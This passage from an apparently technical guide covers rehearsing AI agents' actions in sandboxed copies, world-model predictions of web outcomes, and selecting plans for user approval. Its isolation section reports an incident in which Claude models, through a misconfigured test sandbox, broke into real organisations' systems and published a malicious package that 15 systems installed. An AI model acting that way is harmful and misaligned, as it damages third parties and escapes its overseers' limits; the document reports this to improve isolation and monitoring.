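2. Repeating it does not duplicate its effect. For example, if two runs save a record under the same ID, the second replaces the first.
3. The system can hold its effect back until release, like a message in an outgoing queue.

An action that meets none of these conditions must not run early, however large the expected benefit, and the same should apply to rehearsals. The asking rule weighs the burden of a question against the damage it prevents, but it cannot justify charging a card to find out what the charge would do.

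The second condition protects less well in a rehearsal than in Fareed's setting, where a corrected run always follows and overwrites the wrong one. A user who sees three plans may reject them all, and then nothing overwrites what the last rehearsal left behind. So an agent that relies on this condition also needs a way to remove those leftovers.

Fareed gives sending an email and charging a card as examples that fail all three conditions. The other entries below show how the conditions apply to typical services, but a particular website may work differently.

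| Action | Condition met | How to rehearse it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a web page | No side effects | Load the real page |
| Comparing prices | No side effects | Load the real pages, logged out if possible |
| Editing a document on the computer | Held back | Edit it in the copy |
| Deleting a file on the computer | Held back | Delete it in the copy |
| Writing an email draft | Held back | Write it in the copy and leave it unsent |
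| Filling an online cart | Repeatable if the agent sets quantities instead of adding items | Use the real cart and restore it afterwards |
| Adding an event to a calendar | Repeatable if the event keeps the same ID | Leave out guests, who would receive invitations, and delete the event afterwards |
| Reserving a seat | None, because other customers lose access to the seat | Stop at the seat map |
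| Sending an email | None | Stop at the finished draft |
| Paying | None | Stop at the final price |

Whether an action is safe to run on a copy can depend on details. Opening a web page is normally harmless, but opening an "unsubscribe" or "confirm your booking" link may unsubscribe the user or confirm the booking. Deleting a file in a copy is safe unless the copy also runs a program that syncs files with online storage, because that program could delete the user's online version.

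A builder can sometimes move an action into a safer row. If the agent sends email through a tool that the builder controls, the tool can queue each message and release it only after approval. The builder can't do this with the payment button on someone else's website, so the rehearsal has to stop before pressing it. Later steps then lack any information that the payment would have returned. If a plan books a flight and emails the booking reference to a colleague, the rehearsed email can contain only a placeholder for the reference, and the preview should mark it as one.

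### What a copy leaves out

In the breakfast order, the agent could give each of its four plans a separate copy of the user's desktop. All four copies would still contact real shops, so if each clicked "place order", the user would receive four deliveries. Three of the plans also use the same supermarket account, whose cart is on the supermarket's server, so plans running at the same time could change each other's orders. The agent would have to run those three one at a time or use a separate guest cart for each.

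When *TClone* copies a desktop, it closes all connections to outside servers, because a server cannot safely treat two copies as the same client. Each copy has to reconnect, and the system can restrict access or ask for approval at that point. TClone does not undo anything a copy does after reconnecting. Dong and colleagues describe the same limit for DeltaBox. Repeating a download is harmless, but reversing a change to a remote database requires the other service to cooperate, for example by cancelling a transaction or accepting a second action that compensates for the first.

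Some services offer a test mode. Payment companies, for example, commonly give developers one that accepts made-up card numbers, so a shop's programmers can rehearse a sale from start to finish. The shop's customers, and agents acting for them, usually can't use it. Even when a test mode is available, a successful test payment shows only that the request was in the right form, and the user's bank could still decline the real payment.

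Stock and prices keep changing after the rehearsal. Nguyen and colleagues compared the screens in their copies with those on the original machine after the same actions, and found differences in 2,298 of 237,709 cases (0.97%). Of the roughly 40 differences they inspected, about 70% were changes to web pages, often a different advertisement. The rest were differences in how programs ran, such as an installation that took a second longer. But these were benchmark tasks, and the original machine acted soon after the copies did. If a user considers a plan over lunch, the last seat may sell before they approve it, leaving the preview out of date.

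A copy also leaves out other people. It can show the email an agent would send to a landlord, but not how the landlord would reply. If a plan's success depends on someone's reply, the simulation has to stop there or guess the reply and continue.

### Checking that the copy is isolated

All of this assumes that the builder knows what the copy can reach. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described four cases in which that assumption was wrong. An outside partner had built cybersecurity exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models broke into real organisations' systems. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to the public repository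 from which most Python software is installed, and 15 systems installed it.

Anthropic also found fault with the models' reasoning and actions, but it believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked as intended. The connection was open, so the models did not have to break out of anything. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner.

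The error was also hard to find afterwards. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July and identified three incidents, but it missed a fourth from January, which it found only in August. A builder therefore cannot treat a lack of complaints as evidence that a sandbox is closed.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks its testing partners to block all outside connections by default, except the one to the AI model, and to verify this before every evaluation. It also wants a monitor that can stop a run as soon as the agent goes beyond its permitted scope.

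It also recommends wording the agent's instructions as limits on what it should do, not as claims about its environment. If someone has left the connection open, "You do not have internet access" is false and gives the agent a reason to treat real systems as simulated, while "You should not access the internet" remains a valid limit. For a rehearsed purchase, the instruction should be "Do not place the order" rather than "Orders placed here are not real."

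A shopping agent cannot work in a completely closed sandbox, because it needs current prices. The builder can instead allow connections to a short list of shops and block requests that submit an order. The copy should also contain as few of the user's credentials as possible. An exact copy of a desktop includes login cookies, passwords and perhaps a saved card, any of which would work on the real website. *TClone* limits each agent's copy to the kinds of files and system functions that a person used when operating the same application. If the copy has no payment details, a misconfigured filter is much less likely to result in a purchase.

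The builder can test both protections from inside the copy before each rehearsal. A small program tries to contact a server the builder runs that is not on the permitted list, then tries to submit an order to a dummy shop that is on the list. If either request arrives, the rehearsal should not start.

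## Predicting outcomes when no copy can be made

A rehearsal has to stop at the payment button. To preview what happens after that, the agent needs a world model, which can be a language model. Given a screenshot of the cart and a proposed action, such as clicking "Checkout", the language model describes the page that should follow. A judge, usually another call to a language model, then scores how far that page would advance the task.

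*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys some models that write out the entire next state, which works well for text games and short program outputs. Other models in the survey write only what the action would change, which suits web pages because their code may be thousands of words long but a click usually alters only a few elements.

### WebDreamer

For web agents, the approach dates from 2024, when Gu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024), introduced WebDreamer. Earlier agents had explored websites by trying an action and going back if it led nowhere. Gu and colleagues pointed out that on real sites an agent often can't go back, for example after submitting an order or creating an account. WebDreamer instead repeats four steps:

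1. *Propose.* A language model suggests several next actions and drops the irrelevant ones.
2. *Predict.* For each remaining action, a model describes how the page would change.
3. *Score.* A model rates each predicted outcome 1 if it would complete the task, 0.5 if it is on track and 0 if it is wrong. WebDreamer averages several such ratings.
4. *Act.* The agent carries out the action with the highest average, looks at the real page that results and starts again.

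With OpenAI's GPT-4o in every role, this raised the share of completed tasks on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Without prediction | WebDreamer |
|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena (copies of websites) | 17.6% | 23.6% |
| Online-Mind2Web (real websites) | 26.0% | 37.0% |
| Mind2Web-Live (real websites) | 20.2% | 25.0% |

On VisualWebArena, where an agent can reset the site, trying actions for real did slightly better (26.2%) than WebDreamer but was much slower. An average shopping task took 786 seconds that way, 179 with WebDreamer and 88 with neither.

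WebDreamer's performance depended on the quality of its predictions. When a small model, Qwen2-VL-7B, made them, WebDreamer did no better than the agent without predictions on two of the three benchmarks. After Gu and colleagues trained that model on 3.1 million automatically collected web interactions, the model came within two points of GPT-4o on all three.

### WAC and the option to reject every candidate

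WebDreamer always runs its top-scored action, even if every candidate scored zero. WAC, which Shen, Hu and colleagues presented in *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026), adds a minimum score. If no candidate reaches it, the model that proposes actions receives the judge's reasons and writes new candidates, which join the best earlier ones in the pool. The world model can also suggest what to do before the agent proposes anything.

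With Qwen3-VL-Plus in every role, WAC completed 24.5% of the VisualWebArena tasks, while WebDreamer and an agent without predictions each completed 22.7%. On Online-Mind2Web, WAC completed 16.0%, WebDreamer 14.7% and the agent without predictions 12.7%. WAC completed about four more tasks than WebDreamer on each benchmark, out of 233 on VisualWebArena and 300 on Online-Mind2Web, and differences this small could easily be chance.

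The results also depend on the model. WebDreamer's six-point gain on VisualWebArena disappeared with Qwen3-VL-Plus. But GLM-4.5V completed 21.4% of that benchmark's 56 classified-ads tasks without predictions, 33.9% with WebDreamer and 37.5% with WAC.

If WAC reaches its retry limit, it runs the highest-scoring action anyway. Shen and colleagues criticise earlier agents for committing to an action when none of the candidates is good, but WAC does the same here. This makes sense on a benchmark, where stopping earns no credit. An agent that spends money should instead stop at the limit and report that it found no acceptable plan.

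### One checkout step

In the express plan from the breakfast order, the agent is on the nearest shop's cart page, which shows eggs and milk for $11, and proposes to click "Checkout". A good prediction would be that a page opens with the two items, the $11 subtotal, the user's address, a choice of delivery times and a button to place the order.

| Part of the next page | What the prediction can draw on | Likely result |
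|---|---|---|
| Eggs, milk, $11 subtotal | The cart page | Correct |
| Address form, delivery times, order button | How most online shops work | Probably correct |
| $6 delivery, $7 service and tip | Nothing displayed so far | A guess |
| Whether delivery tonight is still available | Nothing displayed so far | A guess |

The judge would correctly score the click 0.5, for "on track", since going to the checkout is the sensible next step. But if the model fills in a typical delivery fee of $3, it predicts a total of $14, which is within the user's $15 budget, when the real total is $24. The same prediction can therefore be good enough for choosing the next click but not for approving a purchase.

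Here the agent can read the total on the real checkout page. It needs a prediction one step later, at "Place order". By then the $24 total is on the screen, so the model can predict with some confidence that the shop will charge that amount and show an order number. It still cannot predict whether the bank will decline the card or the shop will run out of the chosen milk.

### Predicting a purchase before making it

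In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested predictions made just before an irreversible action. Their agents shopped in WebShop, a simulated online store where checking out ends the task, so the agent can't correct a wrong purchase. Before each checkout, a world model predicted whether the purchase would succeed. If it predicted failure, the agent kept shopping.

All seven agents did better with the check. Allowing up to two predictions per task raised their average success rate from 30.2% to 34.7%. Higher limits did not raise the average further, and with a limit of 50 it was 33.7%. The strongest agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, went from 61% to 65% with up to four predictions, but only to 62% with up to 50. The researchers suggest that repeated checks lead the agent into situations unlike those in the world model's training data.

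This is the most direct evidence that predicting a purchase can prevent a bad one. However, the world model was trained on 70,000 sessions in the same shop, including the shop's assessment of whether each purchase met the request. A real supermarket records what people bought but not whether an agent bought what its user wanted.

### When the prediction is perfect but the agent misuses it

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models four kinds of task: crossing a frozen lake, finding a place in a building, moving objects with a robot arm and pushing boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban. Before acting, an agent could try any action in a "world model" that was an exact clone of the environment, so every predicted outcome was correct.

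Six of the nine models did worse with access to the clone than without it, by four to eight percentage points on average. One did not change, and GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini improved by one and two points. How often a model used the clone did not explain its success. Llama 4 Maverick used it in 99.6% of tasks and its performance fell the most, while GPT-5 used it in 21%. Requiring agents to simulate before acting lowered average performance further.

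Agents often simulated and replanned repeatedly without making progress. The test's design may explain part of the decline, since each simulation used one of the agent's limited turns. A system that simulates in the background would not lose turns this way.

Qian and colleagues also asked the models questions about images and gave them a video generator to show what a scene would look like after a change. The agents tended to settle on an answer and then ask for a simulation to confirm it. If the answer was wrong, a vague request could produce a plausible picture that supported it. The researchers recommend simulating several competing possibilities and comparing them, as WebDreamer and the five-step loop do. An agent can still misread the results, as the judge in the parallel virtual-machine study often did.

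### When the prediction only repeats what the agent knows

In WebDreamer, the same model predicts the outcomes and scores them, so it is unclear what new information the predictions could give the scorer. Chen and Chen (2026) tested this with placebos in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*. They used ALFWorld, a text game about household chores such as finding and heating a mug. At each of 1,590 decision points, a model scored four possible actions, one of which was impossible at that moment. Planning software calculated the best choice.

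The experiment kept everything fixed except a short note attached to each action. The table shows how often the models picked a best action.

| Note attached to each action | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Neutral filler text | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| The model's own prediction | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| Its prediction for a different action | 62.5% | 78.2% | 77.0% |
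| The true outcome | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |

True outcomes improved results by 8 to 11 points and mismatched predictions made them worse, so the models were using the notes. The models' own predictions helped no more than filler. Llama predicted success for 86% of the impossible actions. The two larger models did so for only about a quarter, but the failures they spotted were mostly ones their scores already reflected.

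Predictions from a better model helped. Llama's accuracy rose by 5.0 points when it received Qwen's predictions, while Qwen's fell by 3.3 points when it received Llama's.

Over whole games, by contrast, Qwen finished 81.3% of 134 games when it scored bare actions, 90.3% with its own predictions and 88.8% with true outcomes. Yet its predictions were mostly wrong about where objects were. When Qwen went somewhere new because it had predicted the object would be there, it found the object only 32% of the time.

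Chen and Chen attribute the gain to a reminder effect. Writing a prediction brings together what the agent has seen and what it expects about each option, so the agent wastes fewer steps on places it has already searched. Notes with no predictions, which only repeated what the agent had last seen at each location, produced two-thirds of the gain.

An agent's success rate can be a misleading measure of the predictions users rely on to approve plans, because the agent can recover from some wrong predictions. If it wrongly predicts that a mug is in a cupboard, it loses one step and looks elsewhere. But a user who pays for a hotel room because of an equally unreliable prediction has lost the money.

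### When other people affect the outcome

A household game changes only when the agent acts, but prices, stock and replies depend on other people. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* using Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write orders in secret and then carry them out at the same time. The game has exact rules, so software can work out what any set of orders would have done.

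The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on records of human games. When it received every player's orders, it predicted the whole next board correctly 65.1% of the time. When it received only one player's orders, as an agent planning a move would, this fell to 20.8%. GPT-6-Sol, a much stronger model, was right 40.5% and 7.5% of the time without special training. More training data and larger models did little to close the gap between having every player's orders and having only one's.

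They then let an agent plan inside the models and replayed its orders in the real game engine. A plan succeeded if the player held at least as many supply centres, the game's scoring territories, after ten rounds as at the start. Without the other players' orders, the trained models and GPT-6-Sol predicted success for plans made inside them more often than plans made in the engine actually succeeded. When replayed in the engine, the models' plans succeeded far less often than plans made there. Even when the models had everyone's orders, the replayed plans did worse than plans made in the engine.

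Other people matter less when the agent's own action largely decides the result. Ni and colleagues also predicted price movements on Polymarket, a betting market. Hiding the other traders' orders lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy only from 65.5% to 60.2%, partly because in many test cases the agent placed an order large enough to move the price by itself. Paying a displayed total is closer to the Polymarket case, while bidding in an auction or asking a landlord for a lower rent is closer to Diplomacy.

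### How errors accumulate over a plan

If a model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of getting ten steps in a row right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The table gives the same calculation for other accuracies.

| Accuracy per step | 3 steps all correct | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 79% | 49% | 31% | 9% |

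The best trained models in *From Word to World* scored more than 99% in ALFWorld and 79% in WebShop. General models given no examples, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored between 46% and 59% in WebShop.

One prediction error makes others more likely because each predicted page becomes the starting point for the next prediction, as *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) explains. In *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026), researchers planted a false fact in the predicted state, and a model working step by step carried it into later predictions. Models that did not feed their own predictions back in were more accurate at predicting states many steps ahead.

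In the Diplomacy experiments, the researchers scored predictions by how many units they placed correctly. With one player's orders, Qwen3-8B scored 86.5% on the fifth step if it received the true board before each step, but 55.4% if it had to continue from its own predictions. With all the orders, the score fell only from 97.9% to 94.1%.

Many prediction errors are harmless. A predicted search page counts as wrong if one product is missing, even if the plan never involves that product. *From Word to World* tested how much the errors mattered by replaying plans in the real environments. Plans made inside the world model achieved 96% of the agents' normal success rate in ALFWorld and 67% in WebShop. Most of the shortfall in WebShop came from search results, which the model had to invent. When plans started from real search results, GPT-4o's share of its normal success rate rose from 56% to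 nearly 100%.

A builder can make previews more accurate by letting the agent use real pages for as long as that is safe and predicting only the steps that come after. If nine of ten steps are real and the last is predicted with 95% accuracy, the whole preview is right 95% of the time, compared with about 60% if all ten steps were predicted independently at that accuracy.

*MCP-Cosmos* (Ganapavarapu and Patel, 2026) took the opposite approach. Its agents planned an entire task inside a world model, then ran the finished plan with real tools. Each of the 24 tasks required tools from two or three services. The table compares these agents with one that acted step by step and saw each real result. The ranges cover six combinations of planning method and world model.

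| Planner | Method | Task fulfilment score | Tool calls that ran successfully | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Step by step | 46.8 | 77.7% | 7.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Whole plan predicted | 31.4–38.5 | 100% | 1.5–2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Step by step | 66.6 | 83.7% | 29.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Whole plan predicted | 41.6–51.0 | 100% | 1.1–7.9 |

With predicted plans, every tool call ran without an error, but the agents made far fewer calls and did less of what the user had asked. A preview that reported only errors would have shown no problems.

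The predictions may not be the only cause, because Ganapavarapu and Patel, to save money, did not let the agents revise a plan after a real result, while the step-by-step agent could adjust at any point. They left tests of tools that write or destroy data to future work, so the study doesn't show whether predictions prevent irreversible mistakes.

### Why an optimistic prediction is worse than a gap

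If the preview of the express order shows "delivery fee unknown until checkout", the agent can find out the fee or the user can decide to wait. A predicted fee of "$3" would give them no reason to check, even if it were wrong. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that an inaccurate prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable.

In the asking rule, a reassuring but false preview lowers *q*, the chance that the user catches a wrong plan. If it cuts *q* from 0.6 to 0.3 for the $400 flight, and the plan has a 5% chance of being wrong, the expected damage rises by 0.05 × 0.3 × $400 = $6. The user would have been better off with no preview.

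Choosing among plans makes the problem worse, even if the model is not optimistic on average. If four delivery services would all charge $15, and the model's price predictions have normally distributed errors that average zero with a standard deviation of $3, the cheapest of the four predictions will be about $11.90 on average. With ten services, it will be about $10.40. The agent picks the plan whose price the model has underestimated most, so the more plans it compares, the further the actual price will exceed the prediction on average.

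Ni and colleagues found this pattern in Diplomacy. When the agent could choose from more candidate moves without knowing the other players' orders, the predicted gain of its chosen move kept growing, but the real gain hardly changed. Comparing more plans therefore helps only if the predictions are accurate enough to tell them apart. Before showing the chosen plan to the user, the agent should replace that plan's predicted price with a real one wherever it can.

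Overly pessimistic predictions also cause problems. *SafePred* (2026) describes a safeguard that predicts the risks of an action before a computer-using agent takes it. The safeguard made agents safer in tests, most clearly when a strong commercial model made the predictions. Open models without extra training often labelled reasonable exploration as high risk. In a system that asks for approval, such false alarms would add needless questions and lead users to refuse good plans.

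### What separates the good results from the bad

| Test | Who made the prediction | How far ahead | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebDreamer | GPT-4o | One step | 5 to 11 points more tasks completed |
| WebShop checkout | A model trained on that shop | One step | About 4 points more, on average |
| ALFWorld, single choices | The deciding model itself | One step | None |
| ALFWorld, whole games | The deciding model itself | One step at a time | 6 to 9 points more games finished |
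| Four agent tasks | An exact clone | As far as the agent chose | From 8 points worse to 2 points better |
| MCP-Cosmos | General and specialised models | The whole plan | Fulfilment 8 to 25 points lower |
| Diplomacy | Trained and general models | Ten rounds | Plans did worse when replayed |

The clearest difference is how far the agent predicts past its last real observation. All the gains came from agents that predicted one step, acted, and then looked at the real result. Gu and colleagues also tried predicting two and three steps ahead, but the benefit shrank, partly because the model invented actions that the predicted page did not offer, which made every option look about equally promising.

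Knowledge of the environment also matters. Training turned a poor predictor into a useful one for both WebDreamer and WebShop, although a specialised model was no better than general ones in *MCP-Cosmos*. A builder whose agent mostly uses a few shops could train the predictor on recorded visits to them. For a site the agent has never seen, a general model can describe the usual checkout page but not that shop's fees or cancellation rules.

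An agent can fail to use accurate predictions, as the exact clone showed. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) likewise reports that even reliable predictions used for safety checks may not change what the agent does. An approval step avoids part of this problem because the user makes the decision. The user may also learn more from a prediction than the agent does. If a model predicts "this ticket is non-refundable" from a page it has already read, it learns nothing new, but the user may never have seen that page.

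None of these experiments showed predictions to people who had to approve or refuse a plan, so how much the predictions would help them is unknown. A builder can at least measure accuracy by comparing the predicted price, delivery time and other details of each approved plan with what happened. If predicted delivery fees are wrong in 30 of 100 orders, the preview should list the fee as unknown until the agent has read it from the shop. These records leave out refused plans, and since users are more likely to approve plans that look cheap, underestimates of price will be overrepresented.

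## Choosing which simulated plans the user sees

An agent that has simulated six plans still has to decide which to show the user. The user can choose only from plans that the agent both generated and selected. If those plans all rest on the same mistake, the user's best option is to reject them all.

### Generating candidates

The simplest method is repeated sampling, where the agent's model receives the same request several times and randomness in its output makes the answers differ, though perhaps not by much. *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to clean a ladle and put it on the dining table. In eight attempts, it took the same six actions every time. After training that rewarded variety, its attempts began to differ, and their average length rose only from 6 to 6.25 actions.

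Without training, the agent can have its model write all the plans in one response, so that the earlier plans are in context when it generates the next. *The Road Less Traveled* (2025) reports that this method found strategies that sampling plans separately had missed.

Another method is to vary the instructions. *PathWise* (2026), a system that designs algorithms, randomly adds phrases to its models' prompts to encourage exploration, more often early in a search than later. A shopping agent could use more specific instructions, with one prompt asking for the cheapest plan, another for the earliest arrival and a third for the easiest to cancel.

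The agent can also branch at a decision point. It carries out the shared steps once, takes a snapshot and continues from there in several directions. In He and Lim's flight example, one branch has the traveller land at a different airport, which they had not considered. Branching saves simulation time, but any mistake in the shared steps carries over to every branch.

### Why near-copies waste the choice

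Suppose each plan has a 50% chance of being acceptable, independently of the others. The chance that all four plans on a shortlist are unacceptable is then 0.5⁴, or about 6%, so the shortlist contains at least one acceptable plan about 94% of the time.

Now suppose the agent has a 20% chance of misreading the request, which would spoil all four plans. To keep the average at 0.5, each plan must be acceptable with probability 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 when the reading is right. The chance of at least one acceptable plan is then

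0.8 × (1 − 0.375⁴) = 78%

Adding a plan based on a different reading of the request helps, but adding more plans based on the same reading hardly does, because they can never raise the figure above 80%. The table assumes that the request has only two possible readings and that a plan for the right one has a 62.5% chance of being acceptable.

| Plans for the likelier reading | Plans for the other reading | Chance of at least one acceptable plan |
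|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 78% |
| 3 | 1 | 88% |
| 2 | 2 | 86% |

In the middle row, the plan that differs from the others has a 12.5% chance of being acceptable, compared with 50% for each of the others. An agent that scores plans one at a time would drop this plan first, even though it adds the most to the shortlist.

Robots show a similar pattern. In *PlanDiv*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) found that a simulated robot arm succeeded from 76% of starting positions when given one attempt. If attempts were independent, two would reach 94%. But when eight attempts all followed one plan, at least one succeeded from only 86% of positions, while four attempts with four different plans reached 89%. The researchers explain that repeating a plan does not help if its approach cannot work. On a real arm, their method succeeded in 51 of 54 trials on tasks with two solutions, compared with 40 for a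 system that produced a single answer. On a task with one solution, the two systems did about equally well.

A shopping request can often be read in more than one way, and the agent may not notice. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical teacher who asks an agent what aquarium tickets cost for 50 children and six adults. The agent finds a price, and the teacher checks it against the website and approves the purchase. At the door the teacher has to pay a surcharge, because the agent had assumed that all the children lived in the state. A plan with the non-resident price would have revealed the problem, while three more plans with the same assumption would have seemed to confirm the original price.

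The candidate plans should cover different interpretations of the request before they cover different ways to carry out the same interpretation. One way to do this is to have the model list the assumptions behind its first plan, pick the one that would change the result most if it were wrong, and draft a second plan that doesn't rely on it.

### A selection procedure

In a hypothetical example, a user in Boston writes on Monday, "Get me home to Chicago for Friday, under $350." The user may want to wake up at home on Friday, or just to arrive that day. The agent simulates six plans up to the payment page.

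| Plan | Departs | Arrives | Price | Refund | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thursday 18:00 | Thursday 19:50 | $240 | None | Shown |
| 2 | Thursday 18:00, one stop | Thursday 22:10 | $255 | None | Removed, worse than plan 1 |
| 3 | Thursday 18:00 | Thursday 19:50 | $320 | Full | Shown |
| 4 | Friday 07:00 | Friday 08:50 | $265 | None | Shown |
| 5 | Friday 07:00, one stop | Friday 11:40 | $280 | None | Removed, worse than plan 4 |
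| 6 | Friday 07:00 | Friday 08:50 | $395 | Full | Removed, over $350 |

1. *Remove plans that break a stated limit.* Plan 6 costs $45 too much. The agent should check limits against prices it has read from the site, not predicted ones. It should also apply only the limits that the user gave. If it decides for itself that nobody wants to fly at seven in the morning, it loses every Friday plan.
2. *Remove plans that are worse on every count.* More exactly, a plan goes if another plan for the same reading is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Plan 2 costs more than plan 1 and arrives later, with no better refund, and plan 5 compares with plan 4 in the same way. The agent should make these comparisons only within a reading. Plan 4 also costs more and arrives later than plan 1, but it may be the only one that suits someone who works on Thursday evening.
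3. *Keep plans that differ on something the user may care about.* Plans 1 and 3 are the same flight, and the extra $80 buys the right to cancel. Plans 1 and 4 arrive on different days. A Thursday flight that cost $2 less than plan 1 and landed ten minutes later would survive the second step, but the agent should still drop it because the difference is too small to matter.
4. *Always offer refusal and correction.* The user can choose "none of these" or say what is wrong. If the answer is "I can't leave before nine on Thursday", the agent treats that as a new limit and drafts again, much as WAC regenerates rejected candidates. By contrast, the agents in *DynaDrive-Bench* may not give up while any simulated plan still completes the day.

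The agent should also let the user open the list of removed plans and see why each was removed. The $350 limit may have been a rough figure, and someone who wants a refundable ticket on Friday might gladly pay $395.

### How many plans to show

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues varied the number of alternatives shown to 48 people with some statistical training. The participants reviewed an AI agent's analyses of two questions on which reasonable methods gave conflicting answers. For one question they saw a single analysis, always one with an extreme result, and for the other, three or nine.

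The researchers measured how far people moved towards an extreme result, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely). Seeing several analyses lowered this score by 0.28, but it also added 138 seconds to the review, and participants found the task harder. Going from three analyses to nine had smaller effects, none clearly different from zero.

This is good evidence for showing more than one result, but weak evidence for showing three rather than nine. The participants were also reviewing finished analyses and did not have to approve anything. When asked what they would try next, only six named a specific alternative method. Users may not think of an alternative, so a box for corrections is a poor substitute for showing them a plan based on a different interpretation.

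The agent can shorten the list by asking the user a question, but only if it notices the ambiguity first. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria, 2026) models the trade-off between asking users to say more about what they want and giving them more options to look through. The options have to cover whatever the user left unspecified, so their number grows exponentially with the number of open preferences. With three open preferences and two possibilities for each, covering every combination takes eight plans, and one answered question halves that to four. For the Chicago trip, "Thursday or Friday?" takes a few seconds to answer and makes room for more plans on the right day.

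According to the consumer research summarised in *Decision-aware User Simulation Agent for Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026), more detail about each option can improve decisions, while more options can make them worse if they add trade-offs, though people who know what they want suffer less from overload. If a preview of flights is too crowded, removing a fourth flight is therefore probably better than removing the refund terms.

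A long list can also put people off choosing at all. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, cite a 2025 field experiment by Long and colleagues, which found that larger sets of recommendations could reduce purchases, partly because some people never started looking. *Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025) offers the theoretical explanation that people fear putting effort into the wrong options, and suggests that recommending one option could help. Fewer purchases are not necessarily a failure for an approval step, but it would be worse if a user felt overwhelmed and approved the first plan without reading the rest.

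Each option also affects how people see the ones beside it. Guo, Xu and Zhang give the example of Williams-Sonoma, which sold more of its bread maker after introducing a larger, more expensive one. In their mathematical model, an assistant always shortlists the two products that are best for the shopper. Some shoppers still end up worse off than without the assistant, even though their best product is on the list and has become cheaper. The second product makes the price difference stand out, so they switch to it and lose more in quality than they save. In the Chicago trip, plan 1 could similarly make the $80 for a refundable ticket look wasteful to someone whose plans often change. The researchers did not test their model on shoppers.

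Three plans are a reasonable starting point, with at least one for each plausible reading of the request and the rest showing the most important trade-off. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends putting the likeliest option first and selecting it by default where appropriate. Selecting a purchase by default is a bad idea, though, because the user could then approve it with one careless click.

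The effect of order on a person choosing between plans is less clear. In *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025), the order of 150 films, books or podcasts did not significantly change how varied or unusual people's selections were. But people could browse the whole list, and the measure does not show whether they favoured items near the top. Until someone tests order on a shortlist of three, a builder can vary the order between users and check whether they choose the first plan too often.

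### How the ranker can hide the right plan

Unless the agent shows every plan, some model or rule has to rank them, and the user can't see its mistakes. The 88% in the earlier table assumes that the user sees all four plans. If ranking removes every acceptable plan in a fifth of the cases that had at least one, the figure falls to 71%, below the 78% for four plans with the same reading.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Before Acting*, examined points in long tasks where an agent could use more than one tool next. At 49% of these points, the tool that the model ranked higher had a lower success rate than an alternative in the same situation. Of the runs that failed, 95% still could not be recovered after the agent went back one step, and 76% could not be recovered after it went back four.

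The researchers then trained a separate model to estimate how likely each tool call was to lead to success. It learned from pairs of alternatives in comparable situations, taken from real records, a simulator and a language model's judgements. When this model guided both training and action, agents completed an average of 49.7% of tasks, 9.9 percentage points more than with the best earlier method. The average fell to 41.9% without the part of training that taught the model how large the gap between two options was.

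A ranker may therefore do better if it learns to compare plans as well as score each one. The evidence is indirect, though, because the agents used small models, GPT-4o judged whether they had succeeded, and the method chose single tool calls instead of whole plans.

Rankers also respond to details that should not matter, such as the order of the options. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) found that models comparing two products tended to favour the first. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found the opposite bias with three products, where being listed first lowered a product's chance of selection by 16 to 37 percentage points, depending on the model. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports that telling an agent to ignore position does not solve the problem.

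*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses a better safeguard, in which a model judges each pair of plans in both orders and the pair counts as a tie if the verdict changes. A tie is a reason to shortlist both plans if they differ in something that matters to the user.

Sellers can influence the ranking as well. Buecheler and colleagues added a sentence such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" to one of two matched products, then raised that product's price until models chose it only half the time. With each of six such additions, models chose the product at least 95% of the time at equal prices, but the price increase needed to cancel the effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. The main model in the test was GPT-4o, and newer ones may react differently. A builder can reduce the risk by having the ranker compare only extracted facts, such as price, times and refund terms,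 without the seller's descriptions.

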